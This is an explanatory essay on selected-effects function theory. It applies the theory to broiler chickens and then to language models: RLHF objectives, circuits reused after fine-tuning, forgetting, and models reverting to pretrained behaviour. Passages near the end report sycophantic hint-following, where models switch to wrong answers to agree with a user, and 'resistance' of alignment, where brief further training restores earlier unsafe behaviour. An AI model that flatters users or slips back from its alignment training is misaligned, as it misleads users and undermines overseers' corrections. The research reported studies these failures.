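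Selected functions seem to meet both conditions. In the 1990s the philosopher Gary Varner proposed that an organism without feelings has an interest in whatever helps its parts perform the functions natural selection gave them. Leaves have the function of capturing energy from light, so a tree has an interest in sunlight, whether or not anyone cares about the tree.

Holm (2012), in *Biological interests, normative functions, and synthetic biology*, objects to Varner's view with an imaginary microbe called Arto, which scientists have built from non-living chemicals. Arto's membrane controls what enters and leaves the cell. If the membrane tears, Arto will die, just as a yeast cell would. But Arto has no ancestors and so no history of natural selection. On Varner's view, its membrane therefore has no function, and the tear isn't bad for Arto. Holm suggests that an organism has an interest in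 whatever helps it to maintain itself. This account covers Arto as well as yeast, but it may also give interests to candle flames and hurricanes, which keep themselves going for a time.

In reply, Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, keeps the link with selection but drops the requirement that the selection be natural. Arto's makers chose a membrane that would filter, so filtering is the membrane's function and Arto has an interest in it. Basl and Ronald Sandler had used similar reasoning to argue that synthetic organisms have a good of their own. This reasoning implies that cars and thermostats have one too. Basl accepts that, but allows that there may be good reasons to give their interests less weight or none.

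If only natural selection can create interests, breeding broilers for meat gives them no interest in growing fast. But Moosavi points out in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* that Varner never explains why natural selection should be able to ground a good when human selection cannot. On a definition that Moosavi quotes from Basl's later work, an organism has as an end anything its ancestors were selected for at the level of individual organisms, and whatever promotes one of its ends is good for it. Breeders chose individual birds for growing fast. If human selection counts, rich feed would therefore be good for a broiler because it speeds growth, even if the growth leaves the bird unable to walk, which is hard to believe.

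These views are mainly about organisms that cannot feel, and applying them to broilers extends them. But Holm uses a similar case against Varner. Scientists bred laboratory mice, called oncomice, to carry a gene that gives them cancer. If their selection gives the gene a function, that function is to cause cancer, which is not in the mouse's interest. Holm thinks the self-maintenance view has the advantage of avoiding such conflicts between what a part is supposed to do and what is good for the animal.

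### Whether an explanation can settle what is good

A rule for assigning functions may explain traits well without determining what is good for the animals that have them. Suppose historians discovered that breeders in the 1950s had selected for white feathers and had not cared about meat at all, and that fast growth had spread only because the same genes caused both. Judged by selection in that period, producing meat would be an accidental effect of those genes. The discovery would change our explanation of the broiler, but it would not make lame broilers better or worse off. Replacing the modern-history rule with the weighting rule would not affect a chicken either. If interests followed from functions, either change could alter what is good for the bird without altering anything that happens to it.

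The selected-effects theory was never meant to provide a standard of this kind. Basl notes that, with a few exceptions, its supporters do not think functions give anyone a reason to do anything. Getting from a function to an animal's good requires a further premise, that it is good for an animal when its parts do what selection favoured them for.

That premise sounds plausible because it is usually true. A heart that pumps and a leg that bears weight are good for the animal that has them. But natural selection mostly kept these traits because they helped animals stay alive, and breeders can favour traits that do not. Moosavi points out that when people say washing a knife by hand is good for it, they usually mean that it is good for the knife's functioning. In the same way, feed that makes a broiler's breast grow may be good for the functioning of its growth without being good for the broiler.

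### Interests of the whole animal, or several interests at once

A defender could say that only functions that serve the whole organism create interests. Basl's definition already suggests this, since it refers to selection among individual organisms and not among their genes or organs. But "serving the whole organism" is hard to define. If it means helping the bird's line to reproduce, fast growth qualifies, because breeders let the fast growers reproduce. If it means keeping the bird alive and active, fast growth can fail to qualify, which seems right. In that case, however, health determines which functions matter, the history of selection adds little, and the defender's view is close to Holm's.

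Selection also gives weak support for singling out the whole organism. In *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism*, Basl examines the main theories about whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, and concludes that none of them justifies treating individual organisms as the only things with ends. There may be good reasons to care about the chicken and not about its genes or its flock, but they will have to come from something other than selection.

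Alternatively, a defender could accept every selected function as the source of an interest. A broiler would then have one interest in growing fast and another in being able to walk, and the same feed could be good for it in one way and bad in another. This is coherent, since people also have conflicting interests, as when a job is good for someone's finances but bad for their back.

But the person with the bad back at least gets the money, and it is hard to say what a broiler gets from growing fast, since it does not even get to breed. A defender might answer that "good for" is meant only in a thin sense, as when we say oil is good for a car. This makes the claim easier to accept but much less useful to anyone deciding how to treat chickens. It also leaves the two interests unranked. The weighting rule could rank them by the amount of selection behind each, but nothing in that rule connects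 more selection with a greater benefit to the bird.

### What lameness is like for the bird

Because a chicken can suffer, we can judge its welfare without deciding what its muscles are for. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites studies in which lame birds chose feed containing painkillers, and in which painkillers improved their walking. Lame birds also have trouble doing things they seem motivated to do. This is good evidence that lameness is bad for a broiler, and it doesn't depend on knowing anything about junglefowl or the history of breeding.

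Basl agrees that suffering matters in its own right. In the reply to Holm, Basl considers a dog that comes into existence by chance, with no ancestors and no designer. Its parts would have no selected functions, but torturing it would still be bad for it, because it has a mind. A broiler also has a mind, so suffering is bad for it whatever its breeders wanted.

So we cannot use the broiler to decide which rule ranks functions correctly. Ranking movement above meat fits what we believe about the bird's welfare, but the bird's pain already gave us reason to believe that. The pain also does not refute someone who says that the muscle is for meat, as long as they do not add that growing it is good for the chicken.

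A plant would be a purer test. Suppose growers have bred an apple tree to bear so much fruit that its branches break. Because the tree presumably feels nothing, ranking its functions might seem to settle whether the heavy crop is bad for it. But for the same reason, we would have no evidence like the lame birds' choice of feed to check the answer against.

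## A chatbot trained on human preferences

Breeders made the broiler by taking a bird with a long history and changing which individuals became parents. Similarly, AI developers take a base model, a network that pretraining has shaped to continue text, and train it further on human preferences. The resulting chatbot's weights are the product of two training histories, which can conflict even on a question as simple as what the capital of Poland is.

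### From comparisons to a chatbot

The standard historical example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022 and trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nathan Lambert describes the method's three steps in his textbook, the RLHF Book, which appeared in print in 2026.

Developers first train the base model to predict good answers to questions, using the same objective as in pretraining. Lambert uses the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to show why a base model needs this step. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied "George W. Bush" but went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

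Next, people compare answers. Suppose the model answers "What is the capital of Poland?" once with "Warsaw" and once with "Kraków", and a rater prefers "Warsaw". Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual assumption is that if one answer scores *d* points more than another, a rater will prefer it with probability

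1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

When two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50 per cent chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred to 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices raters made as probable as possible.

The last step is reinforcement learning on new questions. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads most of these answers, so the raters influence the chatbot only through the reward model.

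By 2026 this recipe had become one part of a longer process. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results uses a growing share of the computing. For the preference stage, many developers now use direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. AI models now also do some of the writing and rating that people used to do.

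### The objective and the reference penalty

A reward model only approximates what people want. If developers maximized its score and nothing else, training could find odd answers that the reward model rates highly and people would dislike. They therefore add a reference penalty, which makes it costly for the chatbot to depart from an earlier version of itself. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, InstructGPT's training seeks the model π that maximizes

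E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ E[log π(*z*)].

Here E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] is the average score of the model's answers. In the penalty, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for departing from it. For InstructGPT, the reference was the model already trained to imitate good answers, not the base model. The optional last term, weighted by γ, continues pretraining alongside the new training by rewarding the model for predicting a piece of ordinary text *z* from the pretraining collection.

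KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single question is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)].

Hledík and colleagues used the same measure for the effect of selection on a gene, except that here it uses natural logarithms and compares the new model with the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers "Warsaw" with probability 0.95 and "Kraków" with probability 0.05. A new model with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero, and one that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05), or about 0.83.

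When γ is zero, the best possible model has a simple form:

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

The reference model's probabilities stay in the formula, so they can outweigh the raters' preferences. Suppose the reward model scores "Kraków" one point above "Warsaw", but the reference model is 19 times as likely to answer "Warsaw". If β is 0.5, the best model multiplies the odds of "Kraków" by e², about 7.4, and still answers "Warsaw" 72 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and almost always answers "Kraków".

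### Whether preference training gives a model functions about the world

Philosophers have discussed this training mainly to find out whether a chatbot's words can refer to anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that they can. On their view, a model's internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so.

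They think models easily meet the information requirement, because the people who wrote the training text interacted with the world. Most of us, too, know about enriched uranium only through what others have said or written. The function requirement is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for matching text.

Preference training is their most straightforward answer. They imagine judges who rank pairs of answers solely by truthfulness, and developers who then adjust the model to favour the higher-ranked answers. Training keeps the internal states that lead to true answers because those answers are true, and their truth depends on the world as well as on patterns in text. The model can have the function of tracking facts and still get many of them wrong, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping.

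They are more cautious about pretraining alone. In a 2025 revision they argue that there are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing sentences. Their main evidence is that a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello developed internal states that matched the positions of the pieces. When Neel Nanda and colleagues altered one of those states so that it represented one player's piece as the other's, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

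But Othello has fixed rules and a small set of pieces, unlike most of what people write about. The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), concludes that language models can meet both requirements. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that text prediction alone "may sometimes be enough", most plausibly in "formally constrained domains". The capital of Poland doesn't obviously belong to such a domain.

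In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) answers the 2023 version. He finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. He points out that fine-tuning is not why today's models are so impressive, since GPT-3 beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks before anyone had fine-tuned it. He also does not think pretraining gives a model functions concerning the world, because a network could learn to predict an invented language whose words refer to nothing.

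Grindrod thinks a chatbot's words have meaning because they belong to a language that people already use, whatever functions the model's internal states have.

The invented language shows only that learning to predict text isn't always enough to give a network functions concerning the world. The positions of Othello pieces determined which moves were legal, so tracking the pieces helped the network predict the moves. Text in the invented language isn't about anything, so a network learning to predict it has nothing comparable to track.

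Coelho Mollo and Millière respond to the charge that preference training is marginal by arguing that Grindrod conflates two questions, why a model is capable and whether its states have meaning. They say that pretraining may answer the first without settling the second, and that quite simple organisms have meaningful states. They add that "even a brief learning history" would begin to establish functions in a model that had no history at all. This seems right as far as it goes, since they only need to show that preference training supplies some function concerning the world. "Marginal" is also a less accurate description than it used to be. According to the RLHF Book, the Allen Institute for AI raised a small model's average score on popular tests from 35 to 48 by updating little besides its post-training.

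In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams identifies a model's tasks using an idea from Nicholas Shea, who holds that an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilize the behaviour in the past. For example, frogs kept the habit of snapping at small black things in the air because those things were usually flies, so a frog that swallows something else has failed, even if the thing was small and black. Williams therefore thinks that the two stages of training set different tasks, first producing probable text and then producing true or otherwise suitable answers.

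### The ranking behind each argument

None of these philosophers set out to rank a model's functions, so we have to infer which rule each argument needs.

Grindrod's word "marginal" suggests the weighting rule, but his reason fits the explanatory rule better, because he gives priority to the training that explains the model's abilities. His objection would be just as strong if preference training used as much computing as pretraining but still contributed little to what the model could do. As with the penguin's flipper, though, the relevant history depends on what is being explained. An explanation of why Tülu answered the question about 2006 and then stopped has to mention post-training.

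Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need to rank the model's functions. Their claim that a brief history can establish functions resembles Kingsbury's view that any selection is enough for a full function, and it allows the model to have the function of predicting text as well. But they call prediction a language model's "proximate" function, and goals it achieves by predicting, such as describing the world accurately, its "ultimate" functions. This distinction seems to offer a way to settle conflicts between functions, because we could judge the model by its ends rather than its means.

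However, what serves as a means in one model can be the end in another. In the Othello network, tracking the board was a means of predicting moves. Williams describes a similar possibility for geography. A pretrained model might work out the real capital of a country, then give a wrong answer because the text so far suggests a writer who is bad at geography. Knowing the capital would then serve prediction, whereas in a chatbot trained for accuracy, the ability to produce likely text serves accuracy. The ranking was meant to decide which training sets the standard, because we can't tell which ability is the end until we know that.

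Williams comes closest to the modern-history rule, because he would measure a preference-trained model's success by truth rather than probability. But the model was also pretrained, and judging it by truth alone lets the later standard replace the earlier one. The idea of stabilization does not require this replacement, because pretraining also helped to stabilize the model's answers. Williams may not intend it either, since he says only that such models "can develop" tasks that involve truth.

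### If Poland moved its capital

To distinguish the two standards, Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and nobody retrains the model. The news spreads slowly, and for a while most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. When asked for the capital, the model answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to state the capital, but succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next word.

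It is unclear from the example which task a chatbot with both histories has. Under the modern-history rule, "Warsaw" is a mistake if preference training was the most recent selection and favoured true answers. If the developers included InstructGPT's optional term, they were also selecting for prediction during preference training. The chatbot then has both functions under the rule, and "Warsaw" succeeds as a prediction but fails as a true answer.

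We can apply the explanatory rule only once we have chosen a question. Llama's base model already supplied the right president, and post-training mostly changes what surrounds such a name. If we ask why the chatbot produces "Warsaw" and not some other city, we will probably point to pretraining, and by that standard the answer is correct. But the answer is wrong by the standard of preference training, which is what we will point to if we ask why the chatbot answers directly instead of continuing a quiz or a travel guide.

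Research on how models recall capitals illustrates the first of these explanations. Williams describes a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that some models turn a country into its capital by adding a particular list of numbers to an internal state. They took the list from the case of Poland and Warsaw and added it while the model was processing other countries. The model then produced "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia", but the change had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

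This does not settle whether the mechanism tracks capitals or only the city names that commonly accompany countries. Williams suggests testing this with countries where the two differ, such as Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Researchers could shift the model's internal states towards the real capital or the more common city and see which shift improves performance more. But better performance means more probable answers for a base model and truer answers for a preference-trained chatbot. The experiment could therefore give different results for two models with the same mechanism, and researchers would have to choose a standard before testing a chatbot with both histories.

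Under the weighting rule, "Warsaw" is correct if the chatbot resembles InstructGPT, because pretraining used far more computing than post-training. Measuring selection in bits gives the same ranking. An untrained network that chooses almost at random among 100,000 tokens has to gain about 16 bits to answer "Warsaw" 95 per cent of the time and "Kraków" otherwise. If preference training then raises the share of "Warsaw" answers to 99.9 per cent, it adds less than 0.1 bits.

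Users would surely side with the modern-history rule, since someone who asks for the capital wants the real one. But they may be judging by what they need rather than by any history, like the vet with the penguin chick. A strict reader of Garson would deny that pretraining confers functions, and so could reach the same verdict without ranking the histories.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with exactly the same weights. One has gone through pretraining and preference training, while the other has had only pretraining and reached the same weights by coincidence. They hold that any internal states that owe their meaning to preference training in the first model would lack that meaning in the second. If both models now answer "Warsaw", then by Williams's standards the first has made a mistake and the second has not, despite their identical weights. A historical theory should lead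 us to expect this difference, which also means that nobody could find the chatbot's function by inspecting its weights.

### Truth and the raters' approval

The modern-history verdict was based on the assumption that preference training selected for truth. But when the raters judged the answers, "Warsaw" was true, the raters believed it, and it was the answer given in most text. The training could have favoured "Warsaw" for any of these reasons.

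We can separate truth from approval by asking what would have happened if raters had misjudged an answer. A false answer they liked would still have scored higher, and a true answer they mistook for a false one would have scored lower. Pellets that merely look like flies do not help keep frogs alive, but a chatbot's false but convincing answers do get reinforced. The chatbot's target therefore looks more like approval than truth, by the same standard that makes flies the frog's target. Raters who had not heard the news would still approve of "Warsaw", so the answer could be a success even under the modern-history rule.

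Williams could reply that truth often causes approval. A rater who looks up Poland's capital before choosing will prefer "Warsaw" *because* it is the capital, and would have preferred "Kraków" if the government had moved there by then. This is a good reply for questions that raters check, but when they rely on memory, their belief decides the score and the fact has at most an indirect influence. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this problem by imagining judges who rank answers only by truth, which real judges can only try to do. Whether a chatbot has the function of stating facts or of stating what its raters would accept may therefore vary with the subject and with how carefully the raters worked.

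### Whether post-training still selects for prediction

Whichever of these functions preference training confers, the modern-history rule puts it ahead of prediction only if selection for prediction has stopped. Some parts of post-training still train the model to predict text. The imitation stage uses the pretraining objective, though on a small set of approved answers rather than on text in general. InstructGPT's optional term rewards predicting ordinary text, so it plainly maintains the old function.

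The reference penalty is a less clear case. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that developers keep the model near its original behaviour so that it stays fluent while it learns to satisfy people's preferences. That behaviour came largely from learning to predict text, but I think the penalty does not add more selection for prediction, because it rewards resemblance to the reference model whether or not that model predicts well.

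The difference appears when the reference model's predictions are imperfect. Suppose 95 per cent of relevant texts say "Warsaw" and the rest say "Kraków", but the reference model gives "Warsaw" a probability of only 0.8. A new model that raised this to 0.95 would reduce the average error from 0.292 to 0.199. But its divergence from the reference model would rise from zero to 0.094, which equals the fall in error apart from rounding, so the whole improvement would be penalised.

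The divergence can also be small when the new model predicts the texts very badly. Suppose this time that the reference model matches the texts perfectly, and the new model always answers "Warsaw". The divergence is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, but the prediction error is infinite, because the new model gives no probability to a word that 5 per cent of the texts contain. The penalty mainly discourages answers that the reference model would rarely give, and does little to stop the new model from dropping some of the answers that the reference model would give.

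Continued training on text and the penalty can also favour different answers over time. Suppose the newspapers catch up and nearly all new text names Kraków. Continued training on that text would reward "Kraków", but the penalty would still favour "Warsaw" because the reference model does not change. InstructGPT's optional term would also have favoured "Warsaw", because it drew on the original pretraining collection, whose texts name Warsaw. Replacing those texts would change what the term rewards but would not change the penalty.

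Some experimental evidence supports treating the penalty and the pretraining term separately. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report that preference training made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Adding the pretraining term largely reversed the losses. Increasing the penalty did not fully reverse them, even at 100 times its usual strength, and using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results. The evidence is indirect because these tests don't measure prediction itself, but it fits the view that staying close to a good predictor differs from being trained to predict.

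The penalty preserves what pretraining selected, because pretraining made the reference model the way it is. But preserving a trait is different from selecting it for what it does. The enzymes that repair DNA help keep the genes for a heart intact, and they do the same for genes that cause disease. Repair explains how hearts stay the same from one generation to the next, but it doesn't select them for pumping. Similarly, the penalty would preserve the habits of a badly trained reference model equally well.

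A better objection is that the developers chose that reference model because it wrote well, and would have replaced it if it had written gibberish. This may well count as selection among models. But they wanted a model that would make a good chatbot, and they would have been content with one that wrote equally well but predicted tax forms or bus timetables poorly. Their choice supports a function of writing fluently more than one of predicting text.

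Resemblance and good prediction usually go together, as warmth and weight do in the polar bear's coat. Biologists have to work out which of the two helped the bear, but here the developers wrote the formula, so we know which quantity changes the weights.

If this is right, the last stage of training no longer maintains the function of predicting ordinary text in a chatbot trained with the penalty but without the pretraining term. On Godfrey-Smith's version of the modern-history rule, that function lapses once selection for it is no longer recent. On Griffiths's version, it lapses later, after enough time for a useless trait to degenerate noticeably. The penalty doesn't maintain the function, but it can lengthen that time because it keeps the chatbot's behaviour from varying much, as canalisation does for an organ, so an unused ability decays more slowly.

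The declines OpenAI measured suggest that some abilities had begun to decay within a single round of preference training. Others would not decay, because raters reward them too. For instance, a chatbot that stopped writing grammatical English would soon get lower ratings. But training would then maintain its grammar because people prefer it, no longer because it helps to predict the next word.

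## Language mechanisms built in pretraining and reused in fine-tuning

Many parts of a chatbot's network contribute to writing grammatically, so it is an ability of the whole system. Biologists more often ask about the function of a part, such as an eye. Researchers can also study the parts of a language model by finding the components that do a particular job and comparing them before and after fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model, usually on narrower data). The studies below were not about selected functions, so the conclusions drawn here about those functions are inferences from the studies' results.

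### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog" contain the same words but differ in who bit whom. Linguists call the parts played by the biter and the bitten semantic roles. Tracking these roles should help a model predict text, since the word "doctor" is more likely to appear after the first sentence and "vet" after the second.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested how much of this ability comes from pretraining. (This is Carla Griffiths, not the philosopher Paul Griffiths.) They pretrained four small models on Wikipedia articles, then had them answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking words in a sentence. In one condition they fine-tuned the whole model, and in another they froze its pretrained layers and trained only a simple readout, called a probe, and the vectors that represent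 the input words. For comparison, they did the same with untrained layers.

They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how much the marked words overlapped with the correct ones. The largest model scored 65.8 with full fine-tuning, 44.7 with frozen pretrained layers and 26.1 with random ones. Pretraining therefore accounted for 18.6 points, or 47 per cent, of the 39.7-point gap between the random and fully fine-tuned versions. In the smallest model the share was 60 per cent, because fine-tuning added much less there.

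These shares probably overstate pretraining's contribution, because the word vectors had also adapted to the questions. Griffiths and Musolesi therefore froze the vectors too, except for the one that separates the question from the sentence. The largest model's lead over its random counterpart shrank to 3.6 points, and the two smallest models had no significant lead. This control may be too strict, since a single vector can convey little about a new task, so the layers' real contribution may lie between the two estimates.

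Fine-tuning also reorganised the network. Griffiths and Musolesi compared how layers arranged a set of examples before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the arrangement is unchanged. The early layers stayed much the same, but similarity in the deeper layers fell to between 0.25 and 0.49.

A probe can show that information about roles is present, but not that the model uses it or that training kept it because it was useful. Disabling components is a better test. In the smaller of two versions of GPT-2, switching off neurons that responded strongly to the doer of an action lowered the score on questions about doers by 9.4 points, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. In the larger version, the score fell by only 0.8 points. In the largest of Griffiths and Musolesi's own models, removing such neurons before fine-tuning raised the score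 by 14.4 points, though they ran this test only once. So a neuron can respond to a role without helping the model to identify it. Even the neurons that did help were only shown to help answer questions about roles, and to give them a function from pretraining, we would need evidence that they had helped to predict text.

### Finding what is in the box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) shows the reuse of an older mechanism more directly. The task is to complete a text that says "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on for seven boxes, then breaks off after "Box F contains the". The next word should be "apple". To find the parts of Llama-7B, an early Meta model, that supply this word, Prakash and colleagues concentrated on attention heads, components that move information from one place in a text to another. They found a circuit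 of 72 heads that work together. Some detect where in the list the box appeared, others pass that position on, and a final group fetches the object from there. When the researchers replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output, the circuit was right 66 per cent of the time, as often as the whole model. Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 per cent of the time.

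Fine-tuning the model on arithmetic, which had nothing to do with boxes, raised its accuracy on the box task to 82 per cent. In the two arithmetic models, the original 72 heads alone gave the right answer 72 or 73 per cent of the time. A fresh search found larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original ones and worked in the same way. Prakash and colleagues then copied the output of the fetching heads from the arithmetic models into the original model, and this alone raised its accuracy to the level of the arithmetic models.

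*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes similar reuse in Qwen3-4B, where 189 heads help the model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. When the examples use words in unusual senses, the answer depends on the influence of both the examples and the words' ordinary meanings. In the post-trained version, both influences were about two and a half times as strong, so the balance between them hardly changed.

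In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model's circuit for a task kept about 68 per cent of the heads in the base model's circuit after reinforcement learning, and 52 per cent after training on example answers. This is weaker evidence of reuse than it looks, because these circuits contained about half of all the heads in the model. Circuits of the same sizes made of randomly chosen heads would have kept about 51 and 46 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved clearly more of the old circuit than chance would, and training on example answers only a little more.

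Reuse may also be less common when the base model is bad at a task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks on which pretrained models did poorly. Fine-tuning mostly kept the same components, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate that the components did. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had formed new circuits. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that as a list grows longer, models supplement retrieval by position with two other methods, one of which matches the name in the question to the same name in the list.

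An old part can also acquire a new use. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a model that had learned to backtrack, or abandon one line of reasoning and try another. They found a pattern of activity in its base model that caused backtracking when they added it to the fine-tuned model, but not when they added it to the base model. The pattern existed before it caused backtracking, just as jaw bones existed before some of them served hearing. Ward and colleagues studied only one model, and the pattern also occurs at many points where the model does not backtrack.

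### Which training gave the circuit its function

Pretraining built the box circuit, since its 72 heads already performed the task in the original Llama-7B. Under the explanatory rule, which selection history fixes the circuit's function depends on what we want to explain, as with the penguin's flipper. If we ask why the circuit exists at all, the relevant history is pretraining, and the function is presumably to predict text by retrieving things mentioned earlier. Fine-tuning is the relevant history if we ask why an arithmetic model gets 82 per cent of the boxes right and not 66.

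Under the modern-history rule, the circuit's function depends on the arithmetic training. That training doesn't make box-tracking the function, because it never rewarded an answer about a box. Any function the heads gained from it must be something they did to reduce arithmetic errors. Perhaps they fetched the right digits from earlier in the sum. "Retrieving the right item from the text" would then describe what both stages favoured, and better box-tracking would be one result of that retrieval. If the heads did nothing for arithmetic, their improvement was a side effect, and the latest training gave them no function. Researchers could test whether the heads help with arithmetic by disabling them while the model does sums.

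The weighting rule probably favours pretraining, because pretraining raised the model's accuracy from chance to 66 per cent and fine-tuning added 16 points. But accuracy is only one possible measure, and it measures a result of training, not the amount of training.

In practice, the choice of rule hardly matters for this circuit, because retrieving the computer when the correct answer is the apple is a failure by the standards of both pretraining and fine-tuning.

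### A circuit that follows hints

The two standards give different results for a circuit that Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) describe in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They gave models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer, then added a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B." Post-trained models switched to the wrong option in 4 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of hint. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the state they had without the hint undid 69 to 92 per cent of the switches.

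Gupta and colleagues followed this circuit through training. Post-training doesn't seem to have built it, since copying the base model's settings for these heads into post-trained models barely changed their behaviour. But fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints made a base model follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found the relevant heads in a base model, and the ten strongest early ones had more than twice as much effect after post-training.

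In ordinary text, someone who writes "I think the answer is B" often goes on to answer B, so following hints probably helped the base model predict text. The last stage of training, post-training, rewarded correct answers. Following a wrong hint may therefore succeed by the standard of pretraining but fail by that of post-training.

Recent training probably strengthened these heads because close attention to the prompt helped with some of the tasks. Susceptibility to hints came with it, as weight comes with warmth in a polar bear's coat. Training that rewards correct answers is unlikely to have favoured the heads for producing incorrect ones, so their strengthening does not show that they are now *for* following wrong hints. One of Gupta and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. Reducing one model's attention to the hint removed 75 per cent of the switching caused by wrong hints, but also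 76 per cent of the benefit of correct ones.

All this assumes that training selects among heads. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, come close to observing such selection. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the number of newly active heads rose and fell with the reward, and heads that became active early often dropped out later. Park and colleagues take this to mean that training tries out heads and keeps those that raise the reward. That may be right, but the correlation doesn't show why any particular head stayed. The heads that dropped out also remained in the network and only stopped mattering for the task, so heads competed at most for influence.

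### How fast an unused ability decays

Researchers can stop rewarding an ability in a model and count the training steps until the model loses it, whereas nobody observed cavefish losing their eyes. That count could be used to estimate the period that Paul Griffiths says must pass before an old function is lost.

After fine-tuning, a model may still have knowledge that its answers no longer show. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 steps of training on a new one, but recovery tests indicated that the knowledge was still there. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) explains how facts can stay hidden in this way. Learning new facts shifts the model towards the new answers, and training never reverses this shift because it keeps helping with the new facts.

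Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured a model's internal handling of language as well as its output. They pretrained the model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal handling of French began to break down only after about that point. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned before then, but relearning was much harder afterwards. The gap was far wider in models trained on an artificial grammar, where the internal ability lasted for orders of magnitude more steps than the behaviour.

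Training on English penalises writing French, because any French word is a bad prediction, but it does not penalise the ability to read French. Only this hidden ability is comparable to the cavefish's eyes. A model that has merely stopped writing French is more like a fish that has shut its eyes than one that has lost them.

The two losses also happen in different ways. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to a weight. If every adjustment pushes the weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps. If the directions are random, they partly cancel out, and it moves only about η√*t*. Moving a distance *d* therefore takes

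*t* = *d*/η steps with a steady push, and

*t* = (*d*/η)² steps with random ones.

Making the learning rate ten times smaller makes the first kind of change ten times slower and the second a hundred times slower. In the artificial grammar, the loss of behaviour followed the first formula and the loss of the hidden ability followed the second. When Luo and colleagues removed the steady push after the behaviour had gone, the hidden ability kept decaying at the same rate, so it seems to have been lost through accumulated noise, much as eyes might be lost through neutral mutations.

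Developers can change this rate. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, can make the hidden ability disappear sooner, just as a fish population would lose its eyes sooner if growing them reduced fitness. A pull towards the pretrained weights delays the disappearance and can prevent it. So Griffiths's period has no fixed length in training steps, and with a strong enough pull it never ends, as with a completely canalised organ.

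### When earlier behaviour returns

If fine-tuning hides abilities before it destroys them, a little further training might bring them back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews lost their positive style fastest and ended up the least positive. Experiments with safe and unsafe answers gave a similar result, and the initial drop was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

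In another test, Ji and colleagues saved models at several points during fine-tuning and trained each on answers from an earlier or a later one. Training on an earlier model's answers produced a lower error than training on a later model's in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by as little as 0.0002.

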